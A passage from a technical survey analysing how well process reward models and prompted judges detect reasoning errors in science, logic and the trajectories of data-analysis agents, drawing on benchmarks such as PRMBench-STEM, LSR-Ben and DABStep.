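The PRMBench team also built PRMBench-STEM, with 5,504 cases from biology, chemistry and physics. They describe the method as similar to the original one but say little about where the correct solutions came from. They conclude that PRMs do worse in science than in mathematics, but the averages support this only weakly. The 13 PRMs tested on both benchmarks average 57.2 in mathematics, 55.4 in biology and 55.2 in chemistry. Twelve of them have individual physics scores, which average about 56.

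These averages combine large gains for some PRMs with large losses for others. Six of the 13 PRMs score higher in all three sciences than in mathematics, and five score lower in every science for which they have a result. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rises from 68.2 in mathematics to 73.7 in biology, 71.4 in chemistry and 71.1 in physics. Skywork-PRM-1.5B falls from 61.1 in mathematics to 47.3 in biology, 48.1 in chemistry and 50.3 in physics.

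The extension leaves out the alternative correct solutions, which distorts comparisons of the sensitivity group. The Qwen PRM's average for that group appears to slip from 77.0 in mathematics to 76.1 in biology, but only because the mathematical figure includes an easy 99.4. Its scores on both remaining categories rise. The comparison has to be made category by category:

| Inserted fault | Qwen 72B: maths | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Skywork 1.5B: maths | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
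|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.4 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| Contradicts known facts | 73.7 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 64.8 | 45.0 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Contradicts another step | 71.1 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 57.7 |
| Rule from another domain | 72.2 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
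| Confident false claim | 78.6 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 56.1 |
| Missing condition | 60.3 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 43.2 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Deceptive statement | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 |

The Qwen PRM does worse on redundancy and circular reasoning in all three sciences than in mathematics. It improves or stays level in the other six categories, except on borrowed rules in physics, where it drops by about one point. Its largest gain, 15 points in biology, is on missing conditions, one of its worst categories in mathematics. Skywork-PRM-1.5B does worse in every category in all three sciences.

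Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the domain, because the science solutions are also shorter and a larger share of their steps is wrong. In biology, an average of 2.49 of 6.76 steps are wrong, or 37%, compared with 16% in the original benchmark. A larger share of wrong steps raises the F1 on wrong steps but lowers the F1 on correct steps. The net effect depends on the PRM's bias, so its PRMScore can change even if it judges each kind of step as well as before.

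The formulas above give the size of this effect. The "expected" column shows the result if each PRM's accuracy on correct and wrong steps stays as it was in mathematics and only the share of wrong steps changes, to 37%. The calculation is rough because it assumes a similar mix of categories in both benchmarks.

| PRM | Mathematics | Biology, expected | Biology, actual | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
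| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 56.0 | 67.5 | +11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 66.8 | 73.7 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 62.5 | 65.8 | +3.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 66.2 | 67.4 | +1.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 | −1.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 49.4 | 47.0 | −2.4 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 60.5 | 64.1 | 60.7 | −3.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 60.8 | 47.3 | −13.5 |

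The adjustment changes the results for several models. Math-Shepherd's unadjusted score is 6 points higher in biology, but the larger share of wrong steps explains the whole gain, because a model that flags half of all steps scores better when more of them are wrong. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B's unadjusted score is 7 points lower, and about 5 of those points come from the same change. The Qwen PRMs improve by more than their unadjusted scores suggest. Of the 13 PRMs, four beat their expected score in biology and nine fall short of it. The PRMBench team's conclusion therefore holds for most of the PRMs, but not for the two Qwen models.

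Missing knowledge could explain why the smaller Skywork model does so badly. A larger language model has presumably learned more facts about biology, and a PRM built on it can use them even if all its step labels came from mathematics. The 7B Skywork model leads the 1.5B version by 4 points in mathematics but by 20 in biology, 16 in chemistry and 15 in physics. The 72B Qwen model's lead over the 7B version also grows, from 2.7 points in mathematics to 7.9 in biology, though the larger share of wrong steps in biology would by itself widen it to about 4. The ReasonEval models don't fit this pattern, since the 34B version is level with the 7B version in mathematics and 7 points behind it in biology.

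An unsuitable threshold might produce a similar collapse in Skywork-PRM-1.5B. The extension reports only PRMScores, not separate accuracies on correct and wrong steps, so its results don't show whether the model accepts too many wrong steps, flags too many correct ones, or has lost the ability to tell them apart.

In science, the errors GPT-4o inserts may also be easier to catch than the ones solvers make naturally. A model asked to contradict a known fact is likely to choose a widely known one, and a PRM built on a large language model may detect the contradiction without following the reasoning. A solver's own mistakes more often come from facts that language models tend to get wrong, which may be why PRMs do much worse on benchmarks of natural errors in science.

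## Naturally occurring errors in science and logic

Mistakes that solvers make on their own test a PRM more realistically than errors that GPT-4o inserts on request. Two early benchmarks collected such mistakes outside mathematics. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five symbolic tasks, such as sorting words and closing brackets in order. Spotting a mistake in these tasks takes no expertise, and human annotators almost always agreed on where the first mistake was. But GPT-4, the best of five prompted judges, gave the right verdict on only 52.9% of the solutions.

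Tyen and colleagues also ran an early test of domain shift. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the tasks, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each task held out in turn. The table compares this small model with PaLM 2 Unicorn, a much larger version that received only a prompt with three examples. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the score of a program that always answers "no mistake".

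| Held-out task | Small trained model | Unicorn, asked once per solution | Unicorn, best of three prompting methods | Always "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 37.7 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 13.3 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Closing brackets | 33.6 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 7.9 |

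The paper compares the small model with the weaker prompting method and reports gains on four of the five tasks. Compared with the best prompts, the small model does better on three tasks and much worse on the other two. Some skill at finding mistakes clearly transferred to new tasks, but almost none transferred to logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues didn't train a model on each held-out task for comparison, so the results don't show how much the shift reduced accuracy.

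Prompted judges have since become much better at these tasks. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave the right verdict on 64% to 92% of the solutions, depending on the task.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covered more subjects, with 5,975 solutions in mathematics, four sciences (counting medicine), logic and coding. Its score rewards a judge for telling flawed solutions from flawless ones, naming the first wrong step and explaining the error. Scores in different subjects are hard to compare, partly because only 16% of the mathematics solutions are flawless, against 60% in biology. Two judges can still be compared within each subject, and OpenAI's o1-mini lost its large advantage over GPT-4o in the subjects furthest from mathematics. It led by 25.9 points in mathematics,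 10.5 in physics and 7.0 in chemistry, but trailed by 1 to 3 points in biology, medicine, logic and coding.

### LSR-Ben

*MR-Ben* tested only prompted judges. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied ProcessBench's method and F1 score to science and logic, and tested 13 PRMs and 11 judges. It has 3,595 solutions, about 400 in each of nine subjects, and roughly half the solutions in each subject contain an error.

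The science problems (biology, physics, chemistry and computer science) come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. The logic problems come from five datasets, one for each kind of reasoning. Fifteen models, including Claude, Gemini, Llama and several sizes of Qwen3, wrote the solutions. As in ProcessBench, a language model then split the solutions into steps of similar size.

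Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. The science annotators had a bachelor's degree in the subject. When the three disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or argue back, for up to two rounds. Sun and colleagues kept a label if at least two of the three finally agreed on it, and discarded about 15% of the solutions overall.

The annotators also sorted the errors into types. A knowledge error relies on incorrect outside knowledge, while a factual error contradicts the problem itself, for example if John is in New York in the problem but in London in the solution. A computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. Knowledge errors make up 43.5% of the errors in biology, and computational errors make up 46.5% of those in chemistry. In each kind of logic, at least 80% of the errors are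 logical errors.

### The common loss and the extra loss of PRMs

The table compares average F1 on ProcessBench with F1 on LSR-Ben. The averages for science and logic are calculated from the results for each subject. All four judges answered without a thinking phase.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben, science | LSR-Ben, logic | LSR-Ben, all nine subjects | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
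| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | PRM | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.1 | 17.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | judge | 75.2 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | judge | 79.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | judge | 72.7 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | judge | 83.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 63.8 | 19.6 |

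The losses look somewhat larger when measured from the ProcessBench average, because that average includes grade-school problems. Measured from the score on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection in ProcessBench, the loss is still about 34 points for the 72B Qwen PRM and about 40 for the 7B version.

Prompted judges lose accuracy too, so not all of the PRMs' loss comes from their training on mathematics. The 11 judges each lost between 20 and 30 points, with an average of 26. The 11 PRMs that Sun and colleagues class as trained only on mathematics lost 35 on average. This comparison understates the gap, because several of the PRMs scored so low in mathematics that they could not fall much further.

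Kimi-K2 and the 7B Qwen PRM give a cleaner comparison because their scores in mathematics are less than two points apart. Outside mathematics, Kimi-K2 lost 26 points as a judge and the PRM lost 47. By this comparison, a little over half of the PRM's loss also occurs in a judge of similar mathematical accuracy, and the other 21 points are specific to the PRM. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 72B PRM also have similar scores in mathematics, and the PRM lost about 17 points more than DeepSeek-V3.2.

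VersaPRM, whose training included subjects other than mathematics, had the smallest loss of any model in the table, partly because it was much weaker in mathematics to begin with. On LSR-Ben, it scored 7.6 points above the 7B Qwen PRM and 3.3 points below the 72B version. Pisano and Navigli added planning problems to a PRM's training. Their 7B model scored 73.6 on ProcessBench and 28.8 on LSR-Ben, only slightly better than the Qwen PRM of the same size.

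### What thinking first changes

Kimi-K2 is far larger than either Qwen PRM and presumably has much more scientific knowledge, so the 21 points may reflect size as well as training. Results for judges with a thinking phase before the answer help separate the effects of size and training. Each cell gives F1, or points lost, first without the thinking phase and then with it.

| Judge | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Points lost |
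|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 → 73.6 | 29.3 → 32.5 | 24.8 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 → 75.7 | 34.5 → 39.8 | 24.8 → 35.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 → 76.0 | 34.4 → 42.3 | 25.0 → 33.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 76.5 | 36.7 → 45.4 | 29.2 → 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 → 81.0 | 55.4 → 56.7 | 24.4 → 24.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 58.9 | 22.6 → 21.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 19.6 → 20.0 |

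Thinking improved every judge's scores on both benchmarks, but it helped the smaller Qwen3 models far more in mathematics, so their loss of accuracy outside mathematics grew. With thinking, the four Qwen3 models score within three points of each other in mathematics, while their LSR-Ben scores rise steadily with model size, from 32.5 to 45.4. A small model can evidently learn to check mathematics about as well as a larger one and still be much worse at checking other subjects.

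This changes the estimate of the PRMs' extra loss. Qwen3-8B with thinking, which is close to the 7B Qwen PRM in both size and mathematics score, lost 35.9 points, while the PRM lost 47.0. The PRM's extra loss is therefore about 11 points instead of 21, and only 6 when compared with Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-32B, the judge nearest in size to the 72B PRM, lost about 10 points less than that PRM despite being less than half as large.

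Even these 10 or 11 points may not come from the step labels, because the Qwen PRMs started from language models that already specialised in mathematics, whereas Qwen3 is a general family. Isolating the effect of PRM training would require prompting the PRM's own base model as a judge, with thinking, on the same solutions.

The gains from thinking also differ by subject, which suggests that missing knowledge limits them. Averaged over the four Qwen3 models, F1 rose by 13 points in physics and chemistry and 10 in computer science, but only 3 in biology, which has the largest share of knowledge errors. A model can catch a slip by redoing a calculation, but more thinking won't supply a fact it never learned. The pattern is weaker in GPT-5.5, a large model that gained 11 points in biology, perhaps because it knew the facts and only needed to recall them.

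Sun and colleagues suggest that thinking is less useful for analogies because the judges overthink them. Their results support this only weakly, since four of the seven judges improved on analogies with thinking and three got worse. Abductive reasoning, where the solver must find the root cause of an observation, was a clearer problem for small models. Thinking lowered Qwen3-4B's F1 on abductive reasoning from 19.0 to 5.8.

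### Missed errors and missing knowledge

The PRMs' weakness is far from uniform across subjects.

| Subject | Source of problems | Qwen 72B PRM | Qwen 7B PRM | VersaPRM | Kimi-K2 | Gemini-3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | MMLU-Pro | 33.6 | 22.9 | 44.3 | 47.4 | 61.6 |
| Physics | MMLU-Pro | 48.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| Chemistry | MMLU-Pro | 40.8 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 42.9 | 55.3 |
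| Computer science | MMLU-Pro | 46.2 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 51.3 | 69.4 |
| Deduction | FOLIO | 36.7 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Induction | MIRAGE | 35.8 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 66.5 | 76.0 |
| Abduction | CauseLogics | 8.5 | 3.9 | 40.0 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| Analogy | Analobench | 49.4 | 40.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| Mixed logic | LogiQA2.0 | 36.7 | 27.7 | 41.0 | 47.9 | 69.0 |

The 72B PRM nearly matches Kimi-K2 in physics, chemistry and deduction, and beats it on analogies. It falls well behind in biology and does very poorly on abduction, where it locates 4.5% of the errors while passing 83.2% of the error-free solutions. One possible reason is that a solver can name a real cause that isn't the deepest one. Every step may then be true, and the mistake is stopping too soon. PRMs are also bad at spotting missing conditions in mathematics, a similar kind of omission.

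The 72B PRM fails in the opposite way on induction problems, where the task is to find the rule that transforms one list of numbers into another. It accepts only 30.5% of the flawless solutions, compared with 83% to 94% in the other eight subjects.

Sun and colleagues broke down the verdicts on flawed solutions for the four best PRMs and the four best judges. The PRMs are the 72B Qwen model, VersaPRM, Universal-PRM-7B and the planning-trained model, and the judges are the four in the first LSR-Ben table. "Missed" means the model marked every step up to and including the first wrong one as correct. "Too early" means it flagged a correct step before the error.

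| Type of error | Share of all errors | Missed by PRMs | Missed by judges | PRMs too early | Judges too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12.1% | 67.2% | 28.9% | 14.1% | 23.8% |
| Factual | 9.4% | 51.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Computational | 8.8% | 54.7% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 27.9% |
| Logical | 65.1% | 50.5% | 25.1% | 23.8% | 30.0% |
| Other | 4.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 32.2% | 31.7% |
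| All | 100% | 52.7% | 26.6% | 22.7% | 28.6% |

On average, PRMs miss about twice as many first errors as judges do, and even the PRM with the fewest misses (41.2%) misses more than the judge with the most (35.8%). The difference in early flags is less reliable because it depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which flags a correct step before the first error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions. The other three judges average 24%, close to the PRMs.

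The gap between PRMs and judges is widest for knowledge errors, at 38 points. Judges miss these barely more often than other errors, while PRMs miss two thirds of them. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole loss, though, because knowledge errors are only an eighth of the total. Leaving them out lowers the PRMs' miss rate only from 52.7% to about 51%. Most errors in the benchmark are logical, and some of the logic problems need no outside knowledge. The premises of FOLIO's deduction problems, for example, are meant to contain everything the solver needs.

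The PRMs miss more than half of the computational errors, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the table because checking calculations is what they should do best. Missing knowledge may still play a part, since a calculation in chemistry can depend on a formula or constant that the PRM hasn't learned. The judges differ widely from their average on this type of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 misses 18.9% of computational errors and Kimi-K2 misses 54.7%, which is no better than the PRMs.

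### Length, thresholds and labels

LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps, almost twice the 7.1 of ProcessBench. The extra length may reduce accuracy, but additional false alarms can't be the main reason for the drop. The 72B PRM flags a correct step before reaching the error in 16.6% of the flawed solutions and locates the error in 26.7%. If it never flagged a step too early, and located errors at the same rate whenever it reached them, its error accuracy would rise only to 32%.

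The mixed-logic problems are evidence against another possible explanation, that longer solutions make errors harder to notice. Their solutions average about 8 steps, slightly fewer than those for OlympiadBench in ProcessBench, yet the 72B PRM scores 36.7 on mixed logic and 74.3 on OlympiadBench. It passes 90.5% of the flawless mixed-logic solutions but locates only 23.0% of the errors, the same failure as in the longer solutions.

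Differences in how the decision thresholds were set are harder to dismiss. For PRMs that output a plain score, including VersaPRM and Universal-PRM-7B, Sun and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each subject, using 40 labelled solutions that they excluded from the test. For the Qwen PRMs, they used the models' own right-or-wrong predictions. The Qwen PRMs pass most error-free solutions but miss most errors outside induction, so a stricter threshold would probably raise their F1. Some of VersaPRM's lead over the 7B Qwen PRM may come from this difference.

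It is unclear how much a fitted threshold would help. Universal-PRM-7B had a threshold fitted for each subject and still fell from 77.8 on ProcessBench to 28.7 on LSR-Ben, so fitting alone does not prevent the loss. Forty solutions are also too few to choose a stable threshold, because only half are flawless and each of those changes correct-solution accuracy by 5 points. VersaPRM passes 81.6% of the flawless solutions in computer science, 24.2% in physics and 10.5% in deduction. These large differences suggest that some of its thresholds suited the 40 solutions better than the rest. Its scores in physics and deduction may therefore be too low, even though the thresholds were meant to improve them.

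Labeling errors may cause some of the accuracy loss that PRMs and judges share. Gemini-3.8-flash, the best judge, chose the same step as the annotators in only 51.3% of the flawed solutions, compared with 74.8% for o1-mini on Omni-MATH. GPT-5.5 accepted between 56% and 75% of the flawless solutions, depending on the subject, which could mean that it is too strict or that the annotators missed real flaws. After discussion, all three annotators agreed on between 72% and 92% of the solutions in each subject, but they had read each other's arguments, so their judgments were no longer independent. Labeling errors would lower the scores of both PRMs and judges, so they explain the shared loss better than the PRMs' extra loss.

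The change of solvers could contribute to the extra loss. ProcessBench contains only solutions by Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen PRMs learned from Qwen models' solutions. Seven of the fifteen solvers in LSR-Ben belong to other families. Sun and colleagues show that different models' solutions look different to a language model, but they don't report accuracy by solver, so the size of this effect is unknown.

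The choice of models also limits the conclusions. The strongest general models of autumn 2026 were not tested, so the best judge here is not the best available. The 13 PRMs also exclude GPRM-14B and other generative PRMs, some of which lost no accuracy on harder mathematics. It is unknown whether they would also keep their accuracy in science and logic. According to Pisano and Navigli, Molfese and colleagues (2026) found that leading PRMs also struggle with commonsense reasoning, which gives the general finding some support.

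### Why inserted errors show a smaller loss

LSR-Ben's results seem to contradict those of PRMBench-STEM, the science extension of *PRMBench*, where the two Qwen PRMs scored slightly higher in biology than in mathematics. In biology, the 72B model scores 73.7 on PRMBench-STEM and 33.6 on LSR-Ben. The benchmarks score verdicts differently and take their errors from different sources, which explains most of the conflict.

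A program that passes every step gets a PRMScore in the forties but an F1 of 0 on LSR-Ben. In biology, the 72B PRM locates 20.4% of the natural errors and passes 94.2% of the flawless solutions. Suppose it performed about as well on PRMBench-STEM, flagging a fifth of the wrong steps and 1% of the correct ones. With 37% of the steps wrong, as in the biology set, the formulas for PRMScore give

$$F_1^{\text{wrong}} \approx 33, \qquad F_1^{\text{correct}} \approx 80, \qquad \text{PRMScore} \approx 57$$

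The same weak performance would therefore score about 34 on one benchmark and 57 on the other, which accounts for 23 of the 40 points between them. The calculation is rough because a PRM may not locate first errors at the same rate as it flags wrong steps in general. The inserted errors in biology spread over about 2.5 steps per solution, and a PRM that misses the first of these steps can still get credit for the next, whereas on LSR-Ben it would get none.

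The other 17 points suggest that the inserted errors are easier to catch, which would make sense if GPT-4o makes them mostly by contradicting widely known facts. Such contradictions are among the categories the 72B PRM detects best in the biology set of PRMBench-STEM, but it misses 72.5% of the knowledge errors in LSR-Ben.

The Qwen PRMs find most of the errors in ProcessBench, which are also natural, so being natural doesn't by itself make an error hard to find. Errors seem easier to find when the PRM can check the step using only the text it is given. It can check a mathematical identity this way, but checking a claim about an enzyme takes outside knowledge. This fits the results in biology but doesn't explain the poor results in logic, where the problem often states everything needed to check a step. PRMBench-STEM has no logic problems, so it offers no comparison for the logic half of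 LSR-Ben.

Two experiments would show how much each difference matters. The first would rescore the PRMs' existing verdicts on PRMBench-STEM by whether they identify the first wrong step, which would remove the difference in scoring. The second would insert errors into LSR-Ben's error-free solutions, so that inserted and natural errors could be compared in the same subjects, by the same solvers and at the same length. Neither benchmark's paper reports either experiment.

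## Errors in the actions of tool-using agents

A mathematical solution is only text, so a PRM can read all of it. A tool-using agent also acts on things outside the text, such as files, a website or a customer database. Each step of its trajectory typically contains a thought, an action (such as code or a search query) and the tool's result. The PRM reads this record but usually cannot access the files or database themselves. This makes some mistakes harder to find and also changes which steps count as mistakes.

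### What counts as a wrong action

Whether an action is correct can depend on a state that the action's text doesn't show. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated file system, where a user asks an agent to copy some files into the folder backup_tests. The agent calls the copy command with file paths, which would work on most computers, but this copy tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. To catch the mistake, a PRM must account for the tool's rules and keep track of which folder the agent is in.

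Agents also have to explore. An agent that has never seen a data file may guess the name of a column, get an error message and look up the right name. The guess was wrong, but it took one step and produced useful information. Other actions can't be retried. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that a solver can write several solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the best, but an agent can't do the same with a nonrefundable plane ticket.

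*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to account for these difficulties in its definition of an error. Annotators counted a step as wrong only if the agent committed to a decision instead of just looking something up, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. The last condition can't be meant quite literally, because some runs succeeded after a step marked wrong.

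### A worked example

In this invented trajectory, an agent has a table of shipments and must report the total weight shipped in March in kilograms, each route's share of that weight, and the freight cost at €2 per kilogram. The weights in the table are in pounds, as noted in a separate file, notes.txt, but the agent never opens that file.

The last column uses the scale of DataPRM, a PRM for data-analysis agents that Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*. A correct step that advances the solution gets 1. A mistake the agent can correct from the feedback, such as a syntax error or a wrong file path, gets 0.5. An error that leads to a dead end gets 0. The labels in both columns are invented too.

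| Step | Action | Result | First-error rule | DataPRM's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads a column called "weight_kg" | Error: no such column | wrong | 0.5 |
| 1 | Lists the columns | date, route, weight | not scored | 1 |
| 2 | Adds up "weight" for March and calls the total kilograms | 1,000 | not scored | 0 |
| 3 | Divides each route's weight by the total | 20%, 50%, 30% | not scored | 1 |
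| 4 | Multiplies the total by €2 | €2,000 | not scored | 0 |

The correct total is 453.6 kg, and the correct cost is about €907. Step 2 made the answer wrong, although its code ran without errors and nothing in the record looks wrong. Taken literally, the first-error rule stops at step 0, a harmless guess, and excludes every later step, including step 2.

Jia and colleagues regard the correctness of those later steps as ill-defined in mathematics, but here it is easy to define. Step 4 is wrong because it uses the false total, but step 3 is right because a share doesn't depend on the unit. A long mathematical solution can also contain independent parts, but agents move between separate subtasks much more often.

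The agent could also repair the mistake. If it opened notes.txt at step 5, converted the total and recalculated the cost, the final answer would be right. The trajectory would then go from correct to wrong and back to correct, which the labels of Jia and colleagues don't allow. In *AgentProcessBench*, steps that depend on an error count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it, and the correcting step counts as correct.

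Even with such a rule, projects disagree about the harmless guess in step 0. DataPRM's scale gives it half credit. Rahman and colleagues would probably not call it an error, since the agent was only reading. *AgentProcessBench* has a neutral label for exploration, but it also reports that many first errors in its search tasks are calls with invalid syntax or format, so its annotators might well mark the guess as wrong. A PRM that matched one of these benchmarks perfectly could still lose points on the others.

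### Recovery and silent failure in real runs

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs by agents in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in terminal tasks, probably because a failing test often exposes a programming mistake and a passing test confirms the fix. A solver working on a mathematics problem gets no such outside feedback.

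Errors also tended to follow one another. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. But in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself, so the failure could not be detected from that step alone.

First-error localisation doesn't suit every failure, either. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. All these figures warrant some caution because the preprint still contains placeholder text, and Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery rates and the comparisons between domains as only directional.

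### General PRMs on data-analysis agents

In a pilot study, Qiu and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs can supervise agents that write code to analyse data. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, made up to 16 attempts at each question in a subset of DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data analysis. A PRM then chose which attempt to keep. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and two generative PRMs, GenPRM-32B and ThinkPRM-14B.

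With 16 attempts, ThinkPRM raised the share of right answers from 32.67% to 40.00%. But none of the three PRMs did better than a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without evaluating the steps.

Qiu and colleagues traced the problem to two kinds of misjudgement. One involves grounding errors, where the agent's assumption about the data turns out to be false, as in step 0 of the worked example. In a real case, the agent tried to read a column called "dataset" before it had inspected the file, and got an error. The researchers collected such steps from runs that reached the right answer and found that the PRMs often scored these steps low. The low scores are understandable by the standards of mathematics, where a false assumption is an error even if the solver corrects it later. But they do harm when used to choose which run to keep, because they penalise an agent for learning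 about its data.

PRMs can also miss silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but produces a wrong result. One agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around planned roads on a map of deforestation. The program reported saving the image, and a PRM marked the step as correct, but the zone was missing from the map. A PRM that reads only the record can't detect this unless it finds the fault in the code.

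The broader evidence on silent errors is indirect. Qiu and colleagues prompted a smaller general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, to act as the PRM. It selected better runs when it could execute code itself, and better still when it could do so over several rounds. This result shows that access to the files helps, but the experiment doesn't measure how many silent errors the three PRMs miss.

The two failures make each other worse when a PRM ranks whole runs. In an invented example, one agent guesses a wrong column name, lists the columns, reads notes.txt and computes the right total. A PRM trained on mathematics might score these four steps 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average of 0.70. A second agent lists the columns and then mistakes pounds for kilograms. Both steps look fine and score 0.9, so the PRM ranks the run with the wrong answer higher. On DataPRM's scale, the first run would average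 0.875 and the second 0.5.

### DataPRM

DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters and works much like the agents it judges. It reads the task, the steps so far and its own earlier verdicts. It then writes code, runs it in the agent's environment and reads the result, repeating this until it gives a score and a reason. It can also send questions about a document or an image to other models. In the worked example, it could open notes.txt after step 2 and find the unit. These checks take time, and DataPRM uses about three times as many tokens per judgement as GenPRM, though it can check many steps in parallel.

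To build the training data, Qiu and colleagues gathered scientific data files from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3.2, another large general model, write many of the questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct attempted each question four times, and the researchers kept the attempts only if their final answers differed. Qwen then drafted labels for the steps and explanations of the errors. Human experts checked the explanations for each category of error, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used these as examples when it assigned the final labels. This produced more than 7,000 training cases. The experts manually checked 100 labels and agreed with 86% of them.

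The main test used all of DABStep and 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when each method chose among several attempts by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct.

| Method of choosing | DABStep, 4 attempts | DABStep, 16 attempts | ScienceAgentBench, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 33.1 | 36.9 | 24.4 |
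| Qwen3-235B judging its own runs | 35.6 | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.6 | 28.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 24.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.1 | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| GenPRM-32B | 32.7 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| DataPRM (4B) | 37.1 | 40.9 | 25.6 |

When the two Qwen PRMs and Math-Shepherd had more attempts to choose from, success on DABStep fell. With the 7B Qwen PRM, it fell from 20.9% to 14.6% on the hard questions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but it also contains more flawed runs that a PRM can overrate, and these PRMs evidently picked them.

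The 7B Qwen PRM's choices may even have been worse than random ones. Qiu and colleagues report that DataPRM gained 11.28 points on DABStep, which implies a baseline of about 29.6%, presumably the success rate of a single attempt. The 7B Qwen PRM reached only 24.0% with 16 attempts to choose from. The two generative PRMs did better, as some generative PRMs did on harder mathematics, but both still scored below the majority vote.

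DataPRM's lead over the stronger baselines is small. On DABStep with 16 attempts, it solved about 5 more of the 450 questions than Qwen3-235B did by judging its own runs. On ScienceAgentBench, it solved one more task out of 78. DataPRM has about a sixtieth of the parameters, so the result is still useful when cost matters.

With 16 attempts on DABStep, most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematics PRMs probably comes from its training on data-analysis steps, and perhaps partly from its base model, rather than from running code in the environment. A version that reasoned in writing but ran no code scored 38.9%, already well above GenPRM's 34.2%. Running code over several rounds raised this to 39.8%, and the three-way reward raised it to 40.9%. Running code helped more with four attempts, raising the score from 33.8% to 36.7%.

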